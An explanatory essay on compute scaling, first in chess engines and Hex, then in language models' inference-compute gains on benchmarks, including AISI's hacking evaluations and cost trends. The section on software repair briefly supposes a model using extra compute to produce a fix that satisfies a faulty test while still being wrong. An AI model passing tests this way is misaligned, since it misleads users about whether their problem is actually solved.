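The gain from an extra ply fell by about half between the first match and the last. Heinz was 95% confident that it was not constant, and Haworth showed that he could have been more confident. Heinz had treated every game as either a win or a loss, counting two draws as one of each, which exaggerates the effect of luck. If the deeper version scores *s* per game on average and draws a fraction *d* of its games, then

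variance of one game = s(1 − s) − d/4

Heinz had left out the last term. In the 12-ply match, including it reduces the typical effect of luck on the score from 0.89 percentage points to 0.59. He had also required that the error ranges of two matches not overlap, which is stricter than testing whether their scores differ by more than luck would produce. With both corrections, Haworth was more than 99.9% confident of a decline across the matches at 6, 8, 10 and 12 plies, and across those at 7, 9 and 11. Neighbouring matches were harder to separate. For example, he was only 68% confident of a decline between 8 and 9 plies, because the scores were so close.

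This is good evidence of diminishing returns for one engine. Haworth asked how far the result depended on Fritz itself, which can't be determined from one engine's games. Elo per ply is also a problematic unit for comparing engines from different periods. In *Computer Chess Strength*, jack512 asked whether Ken Thompson's figures still held. Hyatt put the gain at about 50 Elo per ply, but added that an extra ply often took less than twice the time. Modern engines skip so much of the tree that each ply takes less time and adds less strength. A fall from 246 Elo per ply to 50 therefore greatly exaggerates the decline in the strength a faster machine adds.

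### How many games a measurement needs

H.G. Muller has a convenient rule for the effect of luck, which Tavgen (2025), in *How do you organize a self-play?*, quotes. In a match of *N* independent games, luck typically moves the score by about 40%/√N. For 150 games that is about 3%, or 4.5 points. To be reasonably sure that one engine is stronger than another, a tester needs a lead of about twice that size. By this rule, the numbers of games needed are roughly:

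| True difference in Elo | Expected score | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 33 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 770 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 3,100 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 12,400 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many games. Testing for diminishing returns is even harder because it means comparing two gains that are each uncertain. A tester would need about 7,000 games in each of two matches to distinguish a gain of 100 Elo from one of 90. With 20 games in each match, luck typically moves the difference between the two gains by about 95 Elo, so Ken Thompson could have missed a large decline. Heinz's rule was at least 1,000 games per match, which was enough because the decline in Fritz was so large.

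Muller's rule applies only to independent games. Tavgen had 150-game results that were off by far more than 4.5 points, and Muller thought this was probably because every game began from the same position. Many games might then be identical until after the decisive mistake. If each distinct game occurred five times, 150 games would contain 30 independent results, and luck would typically move the score by 11 points instead of 4.5.

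Testers can also be wrong about how much computation an engine used. In a thread started by Duplicate (2018), *Leela's rating at zero (or very few) nodes*, a forum member called Jupiter tried to find out how well Stockfish 9 played at about 1,000 nodes per move. He gave it four seconds for the game plus 0.05 seconds per move, and it beat the engine Hiarcs 14 by 7.5 to 4.5, a lead of 90 Elo with an error margin of 281. But when he limited Stockfish to exactly 1,000 nodes, Hiarcs won 8–0. More games at the original time limit would not have corrected the mistake, because the limit was much too long. At the speed of 148,000 nodes per second that Jupiter had measured, the extra 0.05 seconds alone allowed 7,400 nodes.

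### Why self-play can exaggerate the gain

Matching an engine against a slower copy of itself changes only the compute, but the measured gain may not carry over to other opponents. Both copies evaluate positions in the same way, so the faster one usually finds whatever the slower one finds, plus a little more. It can often predict the slower copy's reply and find the flaw in it. A different engine might steer the game into a kind of position that both copies misjudge, where extra search helps much less.

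The available figures fit this explanation. The table compares four self-play results with two other estimates from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Neil Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022). (Neil Thompson is not the Ken Thompson who built Belle.) The Stockfish self-play result is from *Diminishing returns for Stockfish 9*, and the other three are from Heinz's survey.

| Engine or study | What varied | Data | Elo per doubling |
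|---|---|---|---|
| Belle, 1982 | Depth, in self-play | 100 games | about 100 |
| TechMate, 1988 | Thinking time, in self-play | 6,882 games | 156 |
| Zugzwang, 1994 | Number of processors, in self-play | 450 games | 109 |
| Stockfish 9 | Thinking time, in self-play | 1,000 games | 109 |
| Deep Blue team's planning estimate | Machine speed | Not given | 60 |
| Neil Thompson and colleagues | Different programs, 1957 to 2019 | 31 observations | 73 |

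All the self-play figures are higher than the other two. The figure of 73 comes from comparing old programs with new ones, so it includes some of the benefit of better software and should, if anything, be too high. But the engines, opponents and periods all differ, so the table can't show how large the self-play bias is.

The gain also depends heavily on thinking time. The 109 Elo for Stockfish 9 comes from very fast games. In the much longer games of the Swedish rating list, the same version gained only 40 Elo from a newer machine with twice as many cores and a faster clock. Self-play bias can't explain much of that gap, because the copy on the newer machine led by only about 61 Elo when the two copies played each other. More likely, both copies already had so much time that extra speed seldom changed the result. A claim such as "100 Elo per doubling" should therefore specify the thinking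 time before the doubling, because the same engine can gain 100 Elo in a one-minute game and far less in a long one.

### Draws and unbalanced openings

In Heinz's Fritz matches, draws rose from 31% of games to 53% as the search got deeper, while losses stayed at around 11%. Draws pull the score towards one half, and the Elo formula uses only the score. If the stronger engine never loses but draws a fraction *d* of its games, its score is 1 − d/2, so its measured lead is

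lead = 400 × log10((2 − d)/d)

If the stronger engine wins every game that isn't drawn, its advantage is 191 Elo when half the games are drawn but only 35 Elo when 90% are drawn.

The last column of the Fritz table helps separate this effect from a real decline. Up to ten plies, the deeper version won about four or more games for each one it lost, and this ratio showed no overall decline. Its Elo gain still fell from 159 to 115, entirely because of the additional draws. At 11 and 12 plies, it won only about three games for each loss, a drop too large to be explained by chance. So the extra ply seems to have become less useful only near the end of the experiment. Measured in points, the whole fall still counts as diminishing returns, since a draw is worth half a point however well the stronger engine played.

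Participants at the 2022 championships discussed over dinner whether any engine could reach 4000 Elo, and *The 2022 World Computer Chess Championships* gives arguments on both sides. The best ratings had risen from 1600 to almost 3600 in 52 years and were still rising, though more slowly, but the top engines hardly ever beat one another. An engine 400 Elo ahead of the current leader would have to score 91% against it, which means winning at least 82% of their games. If chess is a draw with good play, even unlimited hardware might not be enough to do that. A rating list might still reach 4000 through a long series of engines, each a little stronger than the last.

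Organisers can reduce the number of draws by choosing the openings. In the Top Chess Engine Championship, engines start from preselected positions, often ones that favour White, and play each position twice with colours reversed. A balanced opening usually produces two draws. If the opening favours White too heavily, White wins both games and the engines still finish level. The most useful openings are near the border between a draw and a win, where the stronger engine may win with White and draw with Black.

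Suppose the better engine wins 2% of its games from balanced openings and draws the rest. It scores 51%, a lead of 7 Elo. Now suppose that from unbalanced openings it wins 60% of its games as White and draws the rest, and loses 40% of its games as Black and draws the rest. It scores 55%, a lead of 35 Elo, which is five times as large even though the engines are the same.

Most of that increase only stretches the Elo scale. Decisive games also make the results more variable, so in this example the tester still needs about 100 games, down from about 200, to be reasonably sure which engine is better. That reduction is useful but much smaller than the Elo figures suggest. Because the scale stretches, gains per doubling measured from different sets of openings are not comparable.

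### Hardware's share of progress

Chess engines have become much stronger since the 1950s, partly because computers have improved. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace estimated that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware to progress across six fields. Her chess data were very noisy but consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the improvement.

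Neil Thompson and colleagues attributed more of the gain in playing strength to hardware. They collected ratings and speeds for chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and for Go programs from 1990 onwards.

| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main analysis | 31 | 104 |
| Elo for ten times the computing power | 242 | 246 |
| Share of the variation in rating that goes with computing power | 88% | 49% |
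| Average improvement per year | 37.6 Elo | 84 Elo |
| Average growth in computing power per year | 38% | 95% |

For chess, multiplying the yearly growth in computing power by the Elo gain per tenfold increase in compute gives about 34 Elo a year, nearly all of the actual yearly improvement of 37.6.

But programmers improved their software in the same years that machines got faster, so the analysis can't separate the two effects. Suppose ten times the speed adds 120 Elo, and better software adds another 120 in the time machines take to become ten times as fast. A chart of rating against speed would show a gain of 240 Elo for each tenfold increase, and speed would appear to explain almost all the variation in rating. Hardware's true share of the gain would be only half, as Grace estimated.

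The 88% and 49% measure how closely the programs follow a straight line, so they are also a poorer guide to hardware's share of the improvement than they seem. For Go, the same multiplication as for chess gives hardware about 71 of the 84 Elo gained per year, which is far more than 49%. Go's percentage is lower mainly because Go programs with similar computing power differed a lot in strength.

Neil Thompson and colleagues base their case that computing power caused the improvement mainly on experiments by engineers, who can run the same program for longer and see whether it does better, and on people's continued spending on bigger machines. They concede that the experimental evidence may be weaker for chess after 1997, because machines have become cheaper since then and people may have taken less care to prove that extra power helped. They also say that their figures implicitly include the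 algorithm changes needed to use the extra power.

Comparing Deep Blue with Stockfish gives strong evidence that software mattered. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second when it beat Kasparov. Stockfish examined about 70 million per second in its first match with AlphaZero, but was a far stronger player than Deep Blue.

The best way to separate the effects of hardware and software is to run a modern engine at the speed of an old machine. Hippke did this in posts on the forum LessWrong. Neil Thompson and colleagues report that Hippke found a modern engine on a single 100 MHz 486 processor from 1994 would have played at Kasparov's level, several years before Deep Blue did so with far more computing power. Old programs also play much better on modern hardware.

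Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) explains how to estimate a chess engine's rating on an old computer without using one. Stockfish 8, running on a typical computer from 2020 with 90 seconds for 40 moves, plays a copy of itself that has 45 seconds. Further halvings of the time represent slower machines, and adding up the rating lost at each halving gives the estimate.

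The errors also add up. If each match has 100 games, as in the post's example, luck typically moves each result by about 30 Elo, and the total over ten halvings by about 95. If self-play also exaggerates each loss by 10 Elo, the total will be 100 Elo too large. This exaggeration would make the engine look weaker on the old machine than it was, so correcting it would strengthen Hippke's conclusion that good software could have beaten Kasparov on cheap hardware.

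Even a perfect experiment might not give a single figure for hardware's share, because good software can make better use of a good machine. Take these invented ratings:

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 2000 | 2200 |
| New program | 2300 | 2700 |

The total improvement is 700 Elo. Software adds 300 and hardware 400 if the owner changes the program first, but software adds 500 and hardware 200 if the owner changes the machine first. Software's share is therefore 43% or 71%, depending on the order, and both figures are correct. This difference would be expected if the new program can use many cores and the old one can't, which was Hyatt's reason for objecting to the eight-core limit. The most informative report would give all four ratings and leave out the shares.

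### Training and playing time in Hex

Engines like AlphaZero use computation both in training and when choosing moves. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how both affect playing strength in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. Hex is convenient for this because the board can be any size and no game can end in a draw.

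Jones trained about 200 neural networks by AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He varied the size of the network and the length of the training, and saved 2,800 versions. Each version played 1,024 games against every other version on its board size, for a total of about 700 million games. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones set its rating at zero as the top of the scale. A rating of −50 therefore meant almost perfect play. The training took about 500 hours of graphics-card time, which is very little by the standards of AI research.

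On every board size, the best rating for a given amount of training followed the same pattern. At first, extra training made no difference and the programs played at random. Then the rating rose by about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in training, until it levelled off at perfect play. Each step up in board size multiplied the training required for perfect play by seven. The curves for small boards predicted those for larger boards well, and the predictions improved as they drew on more board sizes.

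On the rising part, Jones says, a player with twice as much training compute as its opponent wins about two thirds of the time, though the 500 Elo slope implies 70%. He points out that the odds would be the same if each player drew one random number per unit of compute and the highest number won. This is the calculation for parallel attempts at a task, which gives 400 Elo for a tenfold increase. Jones calls the match a coincidence until somebody finds it in other games.

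Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, looked for the same pattern in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes their results as similar to Jones's and explains how to express them as a power law. If strength is defined as γ = 10^(rating/400), a player of strength γ₁ beats an opponent of strength γ₂ with probability γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂). A gain of 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute then means that strength is proportional to compute raised to the power 500/400, or 1.25. For the 242 Elo that Neil Thompson and colleagues found in chess, the power is about 0.6. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is for training and the second for playing speed, and because chess has draws.

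Jones also varied how much the programs searched during play, from 1 to 512 nodes per move on the 9×9 board. Ratings again rose with more search and then levelled off. Each tenfold increase in training let a program search about 15 times less for the same rating, down to a minimum of one node.

For example, a program that searched 64 nodes per move could manage with about four after ten times as much training. Whether this saves money depends on how much people use the program. The extra training takes nine times the compute of the original training, and the program then needs only one fifteenth as much compute per move. Total compute therefore falls if playing would otherwise have used more than about ten times the original training compute. Longer training makes sense for a developer with millions of users, but a researcher who needs one match is better off using more search.

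Neumann and Gros applied their curves to AlphaZero and found that its rating was well below the best the curves predicted for its training compute. If the same law holds in chess and Go, DeepMind could have trained a better player in the same time by using a network up to a hundred times as large. They weren't sure it does, because those games are much bigger than the ones they studied and have different rules. DeepMind might also have had a good reason to use a smaller network, since a large one is slower and AlphaZero had to move within a time limit.

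### What carries over to AI models

AI evaluators can report the gain per doubling of compute, as these studies do, and should likewise state the budget at which that gain applies. A model close to its plateau gains little from another doubling, just as Stockfish gains less from extra speed in long games.

Two systems can also gain at different rates, so which one is stronger can depend on the hardware. AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did in DeepMind's tests. For Leela, forum member Milos claimed the opposite in a reply to megamau (2018), in *LC0 finally?*. He said that Leela's results against Stockfish got worse when both engines searched more nodes in the same proportion, but he gave no data in the post. He also noted that Stockfish's extra nodes are less useful when it runs on many processors, so which engine gains more may depend on the machine.

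Luck affects benchmark scores in much the same way as match results. If a model solves half of 100 tasks, luck typically moves its score by five percentage points. To detect a two-point gain from a larger compute budget, a tester would need about 5,000 tasks at each budget if the two sets were different. Using the same tasks at both budgets takes fewer, because differences in difficulty cancel. Few benchmarks of long tasks have anywhere near 5,000, so a curve that looks flat between two budgets may still be rising slowly.

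The Elo figures themselves don't carry over to tasks like software repair. A chess engine has a fixed goal, and the rules determine who has won. A programmer who asks a model to fix software may not have described the problem fully, and the fix may pass every test and still be wrong. More computation can't supply information that nobody gave the model, and it may only help the model find an answer that satisfies a faulty test.

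A chess engine's rating depends on how much faster or stronger it is than its opponents. If every entrant in a championship gets a machine ten times as fast, the games improve but the average score is still one half. By contrast, if every user of an AI model gets ten times the compute, they may all be able to solve problems they couldn't solve before. Hardware gains that everyone shares therefore matter a great deal when predicting what people will be able to do with AI, even though they have little effect on who wins a chess title.

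## How much language models gain from more inference compute

A larger token budget can add more than ten percentage points to a language model's score on one benchmark and almost nothing on another. McFadyen and colleagues measured these gains for AISI in June 2026, using seven benchmarks and 12 models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The main experiment tested six models: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. The tests covered command-line tasks (TerminalBench), software repairs (SWE-Bench Pro), advanced mathematics (FrontierMath), expert knowledge (Humanity's Last Exam) and medical questions (HealthBench). For hacking, the study reused AISI's earlier results from ten models on 71 short puzzles and five models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

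The study gave the models more compute in three simple ways. Each attempt could use 5 to 30 million tokens in the main experiment and 50 or 100 million in the hacking tests. The scaffold summarised older text in long runs and let the model keep submitting new answers. A second model ended the run once three answers in a row were equivalent.

The main experiment had two versions, one with feedback on whether each answer was correct and one without. Both allowed five attempts at each task, but with feedback, a run stopped at the first correct answer.

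### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain from extra tokens by comparing the score at their own limit with the score at the limit that published tests normally use. TerminalBench normally limits time and SWE-Bench Pro limits turns, so for these two they worked out how many tokens their own runs had used when the usual limit would have stopped them. The table gives the gain averaged over both versions of the experiment, with the spread across models. The last column divides the gain by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget.

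| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
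| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

Relative to the increase in budget, scores on TerminalBench rose nearly as much as on FrontierMath. The total gain was small, but the budget rose by only 37% from the top of the usual range. HealthBench is the clearest case where more tokens don't help, because a 625-fold increase added only a third of a point.

The measured gain depends heavily on the starting budget. AISI also reports that raising the budget from 1 million tokens to 10 million improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Both results can be right, because most of that improvement comes before 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench and before 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. The lower starting point is probably more realistic for TerminalBench, because 7.3 million tokens corresponds to the longest time limit on any task, 3.3 hours, while the median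 limit is 15 minutes.

The study may slightly overstate the gain on Humanity's Last Exam. Published tests allow 64,000 tokens of output, but the study also counted the tokens the model read toward that limit, which makes the usual test look a little stricter than it is.

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam also varied across models by almost as much as the average gain, so some models probably gained very little and others about twice the average. FrontierMath had only 12 problems, so its 11.7-point gain means that models solved less than one and a half more problems. McFadyen and colleagues add that newer models may have seen some of those problems during training.

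### The slope at the budget limit

A model may still be improving when its budget runs out. To check for this, McFadyen and colleagues calculated how fast its score was rising at the end:

slope at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log10(2)

The slope is the number of percentage points gained per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 60.0% at five million tokens and 60.9% at ten million, the slope is 0.9 divided by log₁₀(2), or about 3. In the study, a slope below 1 counts as a plateau.

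By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at ten million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the hacking puzzles at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. Opus 4 and GPT-5, the oldest models in the main experiment, levelled off early on FrontierMath, while the newer ones generally kept improving for longer.

The threshold is very sensitive to luck. Each model makes 430 attempts on TerminalBench in each version of the experiment. If two of those attempts first succeed in the second half of the budget, they add 0.47 points, which gives a slope of 1.5. On FrontierMath, with 60 attempts, a single late success gives a slope of 5.5. The label "still improving" is more trustworthy when every model on a benchmark has it, as on TerminalBench, than when only one or two do.

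A plateau can also have different causes. On The Last Ones, the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, levelled off apparently because it got stuck, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, levelled off after completing most of the steps. HealthBench scores may be flat because the questions mostly test knowledge, which longer reasoning can't add to, or because the grading model couldn't detect further improvement.

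### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher by solving new tasks, by solving the old ones more consistently, or by solving them with fewer tokens so that the budget lasts longer. McFadyen and colleagues measured each separately on six benchmarks, leaving out The Last Ones because it is a single task.

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate attempts. One success doesn't count, because it might be luck.
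- Reliability is how often the model succeeds on the tasks within its reach.
- Efficiency is how many output tokens it needs to solve them.

Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 tasks and succeeds on those 80% of the time, so it scores about 48%. A successor that can solve 75 tasks and succeeds on those 90% of the time scores about 68%. A third model that can solve only the same 60 tasks as the first, but never fails on them, scores 60%, which is 12 points more than the first model even though it solves no new tasks.

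In the study, newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks and greater reliability on all except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four of them but did not clearly improve on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. On TerminalBench, FrontierMath and the hacking puzzles, reach and reliability both improved more on harder tasks.

The efficiency comparison could be unfair to newer models, since the hard tasks that only they can solve may need more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues therefore repeated it using only tasks that every model could solve, and the general pattern stayed the same. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, which the averages don't show.

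These results explain why a low compute limit can hide progress. Much of newer models' improvement is on hard tasks, where a low limit may stop them before they finish. If they had mainly become more efficient, a test with a low limit would show their improvement well, because they would finish more tasks within it.

### What depends on telling the model when it is right

On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget raised scores by 15.5 ± 12.3 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and by 8.3 ± 7.5 points when it wasn't. On FrontierMath, this feedback made almost no difference, with gains of 11.9 ± 10.1 points with it and 11.4 ± 12.8 without. Scores on the other three benchmarks rose so little with the larger budget that feedback could hardly matter.

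Feedback had a bigger effect on the models' gains from resubmitting. The first two columns below show how many points the models gained between their first answer and their best one. The last column shows the effect of splitting the budget across ten separate attempts instead of using it all on one, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds.

| Benchmark | Resubmitting without feedback | Resubmitting with feedback | Ten attempts instead of one |
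|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 18.9 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 28.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 2.8 |

Feedback clearly raised the final success rate on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On the other three benchmarks, the difference could be due to chance. The large gain on Humanity's Last Exam is the least useful to an ordinary user, who can't tell the model whether an answer is right. The study left out multiple-choice questions because a model could guess its way through the options, but on the remaining questions, a model that learns it was wrong can still rule out that answer and try another.

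Even the version without feedback uses the answer key to pick the model's best answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, and there was no drop on SWE-Bench Pro. A small trial suggested that a language model could pick the best answer well enough to recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

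The gain from splitting a token budget across ten attempts depends on how much each attempt can do with its share. On HealthBench, ten short attempts already did better than one long attempt at a total of about 23,000 tokens, but on SWE-Bench Pro they needed at least 23 million to do better. On every benchmark, newer models gained less from separate attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

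All the hacking results come from runs in which the model received feedback on whether it had succeeded. This is fairly realistic, because an attacker who finds the hidden file knows they have succeeded. AISI thinks extra compute generally helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and McFadyen and colleagues take a similar view. This view fits most of their results, although SWE-Bench Pro gained little from extra tokens even though agents can run code there.

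### How the budget changes a trend

A token limit can also change how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI estimated time horizons for its hacking puzzles at an 80% success rate, with token limits of 2.5 million and 50 million. The larger limit raised the estimate from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours for one recent model, and from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for the best models at the time.

Older models gained less from the extra tokens, so the trend is steeper at the larger limit. Among models released over the previous year, AISI found it about 60% steeper. At the smaller limit, AISI had earlier estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months. A trend 60% steeper than that would double them every 2.9 months. Over a year, the first rate gives a sixfold increase and the second a 17-fold increase. (This is only an illustration, because AISI calculated the 4.7 months from a longer period.)

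Anyone worried about a well-funded attacker should use the steeper trend, and would expect a given danger to arrive much sooner.

The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour figure because the best models fail few of AISI's puzzles when given 50 million tokens. The small spread of task lengths is a broader problem for this kind of measurement. Fithian recommends reading time horizons alongside plots of how well human time predicts difficulty, especially as testers add longer tasks. METR's latest update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes such diagnostics for its own estimates in an appendix.

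### Better results and longer tasks

AI agents use far more compute than they did two years ago. Greenblatt (2026) separates two explanations in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. Agents may be using more compute on the same task to get a better result, or they may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more to hire a person to do. The increase in compute therefore doesn't show that each task takes more compute to do well.

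Suppose a programmer costs $100 an hour. Last year's agent did one-hour tasks for $10 each, and this year's does eight-hour tasks for $80 each. The cost per task has risen eightfold, but the agent still costs a tenth as much as the programmer. If this year's agent instead spent $80 on a one-hour task to succeed more often, it would cost 80% as much as the programmer, and another small increase would make it too expensive to use.

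It matters for forecasts whether recent progress came mostly from spending more on the same tasks or from doing larger ones. Greenblatt points out that a developer can spread the cost of training over all uses of the model, whereas someone has to pay for inference on each task. If progress came mostly from spending more on the same tasks, it would slow down once agents cost as much as people. Rising bills would be much less of an obstacle to progress that came mostly from larger tasks.

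AISI's data show how the second effect works. For 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking puzzles, AISI found the fewest tokens that any model had used to solve each one. That number rose in proportion to the time a skilled person needs, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long takes about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. AISI also says that hour-long tasks take millions of tokens and week-long ones billions. That would be a steeper rise than its own formula gives, since a task that takes a 40-hour week should need at most 40 times as many tokens as one that takes an hour.

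This relationship also explains why a fixed token limit mostly cuts off the longest tasks. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. On AISI's hacking puzzles, though, raising the limit 20-fold lengthened the time horizon only about sevenfold. If the limit had been the only thing stopping the models, the horizon would have grown at least 20-fold, so many of the longer tasks must have been too hard for the models to solve reliably, even with enough tokens.

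### Whether costs rise faster than time horizons

The philosopher Toby Ord asked whether the cost of running AI agents was growing faster than the length of the tasks they could do. He divided the cost of an agent's attempt by the hours a person would need for the same task. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or about $10 and $240 per attempt, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much. At its longest time horizon, an hour and a half, OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour, more than a person would charge, and failed half the time.

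Part of the steep rise may come from agents rereading their own work. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history and the agent rereads the whole history at every step. A run of 100 steps takes about 5 million tokens and a run of 200 steps takes about 20 million, so doubling the run's length quadruples the tokens used. If the scaffold summarises the history whenever it gets too long, as AISI's does, token use in a very long run grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Discounts for repeated text reduce the cost further.

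Ord's figures show what it costs to push one model towards the limit of its ability. The next model may do the same task easily, and METR's data on successive models are better evidence of what the task will cost then. The cost of solving tasks at a model's own 50% time horizon, as a share of what a person would charge, has not risen from one leading model to the next. Time horizons also keep doubling about every three months when the agent can spend at most 1/32 of the human cost on each task.

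These results count only the cost of successful attempts. At the 50% horizon, an agent fails as often as it succeeds, so a user who can recognise failures and retry pays for about two attempts per success. That roughly doubles the cost for every model but doesn't create a rising trend. The evidence suggests that Ord is right about a single model near its limit, and that larger tasks explain most of the increase in cost across models. That evidence comes mainly from software tasks with automatic checks, and the pattern may differ where an agent can't tell that it has failed.

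### Trading training compute for inference compute

A developer can get better results by training a better model or by letting the existing one run for longer. In 2023 Epoch AI examined several ways of making this trade and estimated that 10 to 100 times as much inference compute could often replace a roughly tenfold increase in training compute. Jones measured both directly in the game of Hex and found that replacing a tenfold increase in training compute took about 15 times as much inference compute.

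At Epoch AI's rate, the 20-fold increase in AISI's token limit would improve a model's performance as much as training it with between 4.5 and 20 times as much compute. A test with the lower limit could then understate a model's capability by roughly the gap between it and a successor trained with several times as much compute. The estimate is only a rough guide to current models, because Epoch AI made it before developers began training models to reason at length, which has made extra inference compute more useful.

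The rate at which inference compute can replace training also depends on the task. On HealthBench, 625 times as many tokens added only a third of a point, so inference compute could replace hardly any training. The substitution works best where a model already succeeds occasionally and someone can recognise the successes. If a model doesn't know a medical fact, giving it longer to think is a poor substitute for training that would teach it the fact.

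### Predicting expensive runs from cheap ones

Testing models at large inference budgets is expensive, so it would help if testers could measure performance at small budgets and extrapolate. AISI lists this as an open question and is working on methods. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), an essay for the research group Forethought, gives a reason to expect problems with such extrapolation.

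During training, a model practises with some maximum amount of compute per task, such as 100,000 tokens of reasoning. According to Tillman, early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 probably stopped improving once their reasoning reached about the longest length they had practised. Some newer models continue to improve far beyond that length, which he calls compute extrapolation. He thinks developers began to master this only within the past year, and perhaps only for some kinds of task.

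Tillman defines the practised amount, *N*, so that 99% of the training compute goes to tasks that use no more than *N* each. A handful of unusually long tasks therefore doesn't count, because a model probably learns little from them. He then proposes two measures of what happens beyond *N*. The ceiling is the multiple of *N* at which the score stops rising. The slope compares the model's progress beyond *N* with its earlier trend. If *f* is a curve fitted to the scores below *N*, and *C* is a larger amount of compute, the slope *p* is the number for which

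score at C = f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)]

For example, suppose a model practised with up to 100,000 tokens, scores 50 at that point, and has been gaining 10 points for each tenfold increase. The earlier trend predicts a score of 60 at one million tokens. If the model scores 56, it has gained 6 of the predicted 10 points, so *p* is 0.6. If its score stops rising at two million tokens, the ceiling is 20.

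A *p* of 1 would mean that low-compute runs predict high-compute runs perfectly, and a *p* of 0 that they predict nothing except where the model stops. A weakness of the measure is that it depends on the shape of the curve the tester fits. Two curves can match the scores below *N* but give quite different predictions at 100 times *N*, and so different values of *p* for the same model.

A more basic difficulty for outside testers is that only the developer knows *N*. A tester who sees a steady rise up to 100,000 tokens can't tell whether the next 100,000 will help. Tillman suspects that many models have no ceiling, or one between a thousand and a million times *N*. He has no measurements for ceilings that high, and testing one would be extremely expensive. If he is right, a developer's tests could miss dangerous abilities that a rich user might get from the model, even if the tests use as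 much compute per task as the training did.

The gain from separate attempts should be easier to predict if the tester knows how often the model solves each task. The average score isn't enough, because a model can score 50% in different ways. If it solves every task half the time, it would solve nearly all of them given ten attempts at each. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, more attempts would add nothing. Five attempts per task are enough to tell these two cases apart, but not to distinguish a task the model solves once in a hundred attempts from one it can never solve.

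Results from a new benchmark, FrontierML, suggest that cheap runs can work well over a short distance. Induction Labs published it in October 2026, with 21 long machine-learning tasks. An agent gets 12 hours on an ordinary computer and a wallet of $10, $50 or $200 to spend on compute and data. EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) gives these scores:

| Model | $10 | $50 | $200 |
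|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.4 | 52.4 | 58.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 25.5 | – | 29.6 |

Opus 5.5 gained 7 points when spending rose from $10 to $50, or 10 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, it would score 58.4 at $200, and it actually scored 58.8. This is encouraging but limited evidence that the trend holds, because it is only one prediction over a fourfold increase.

Opus 5.5's slope would have been a poor predictor of Kimi K3.1 Pro's score. Kimi gained only about 3 points per tenfold increase in budget, and with 21 tasks even that could be luck. The gap between the two models grew from 20 points to 29 as the budget rose, and Kimi with $200 did much worse than Opus with $10. At its rate of improvement, Kimi would need about $20 million to match Opus's $10 score. That figure mainly shows that extra spending is a poor substitute for ability on these tasks.

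Agents can spend the wallet on training models as well as on inference. EconoTimes reports that in 28% of runs they either trained a model from scratch or added newly trained parts to an existing one. FrontierML therefore measures how well an agent uses money for research, which includes deciding what to buy.

Runs with small token budgets are least informative when a task gives no credit for partial progress. If AISI had tested models on The Last Ones with 2.5 million tokens and recorded only whether they finished, every model would have scored zero, and a tester couldn't have used those scores to predict results with more tokens. Counting how many of the 32 steps each model completes gives the tester a trend to extrapolate, though the later steps may be harder than the earlier ones.

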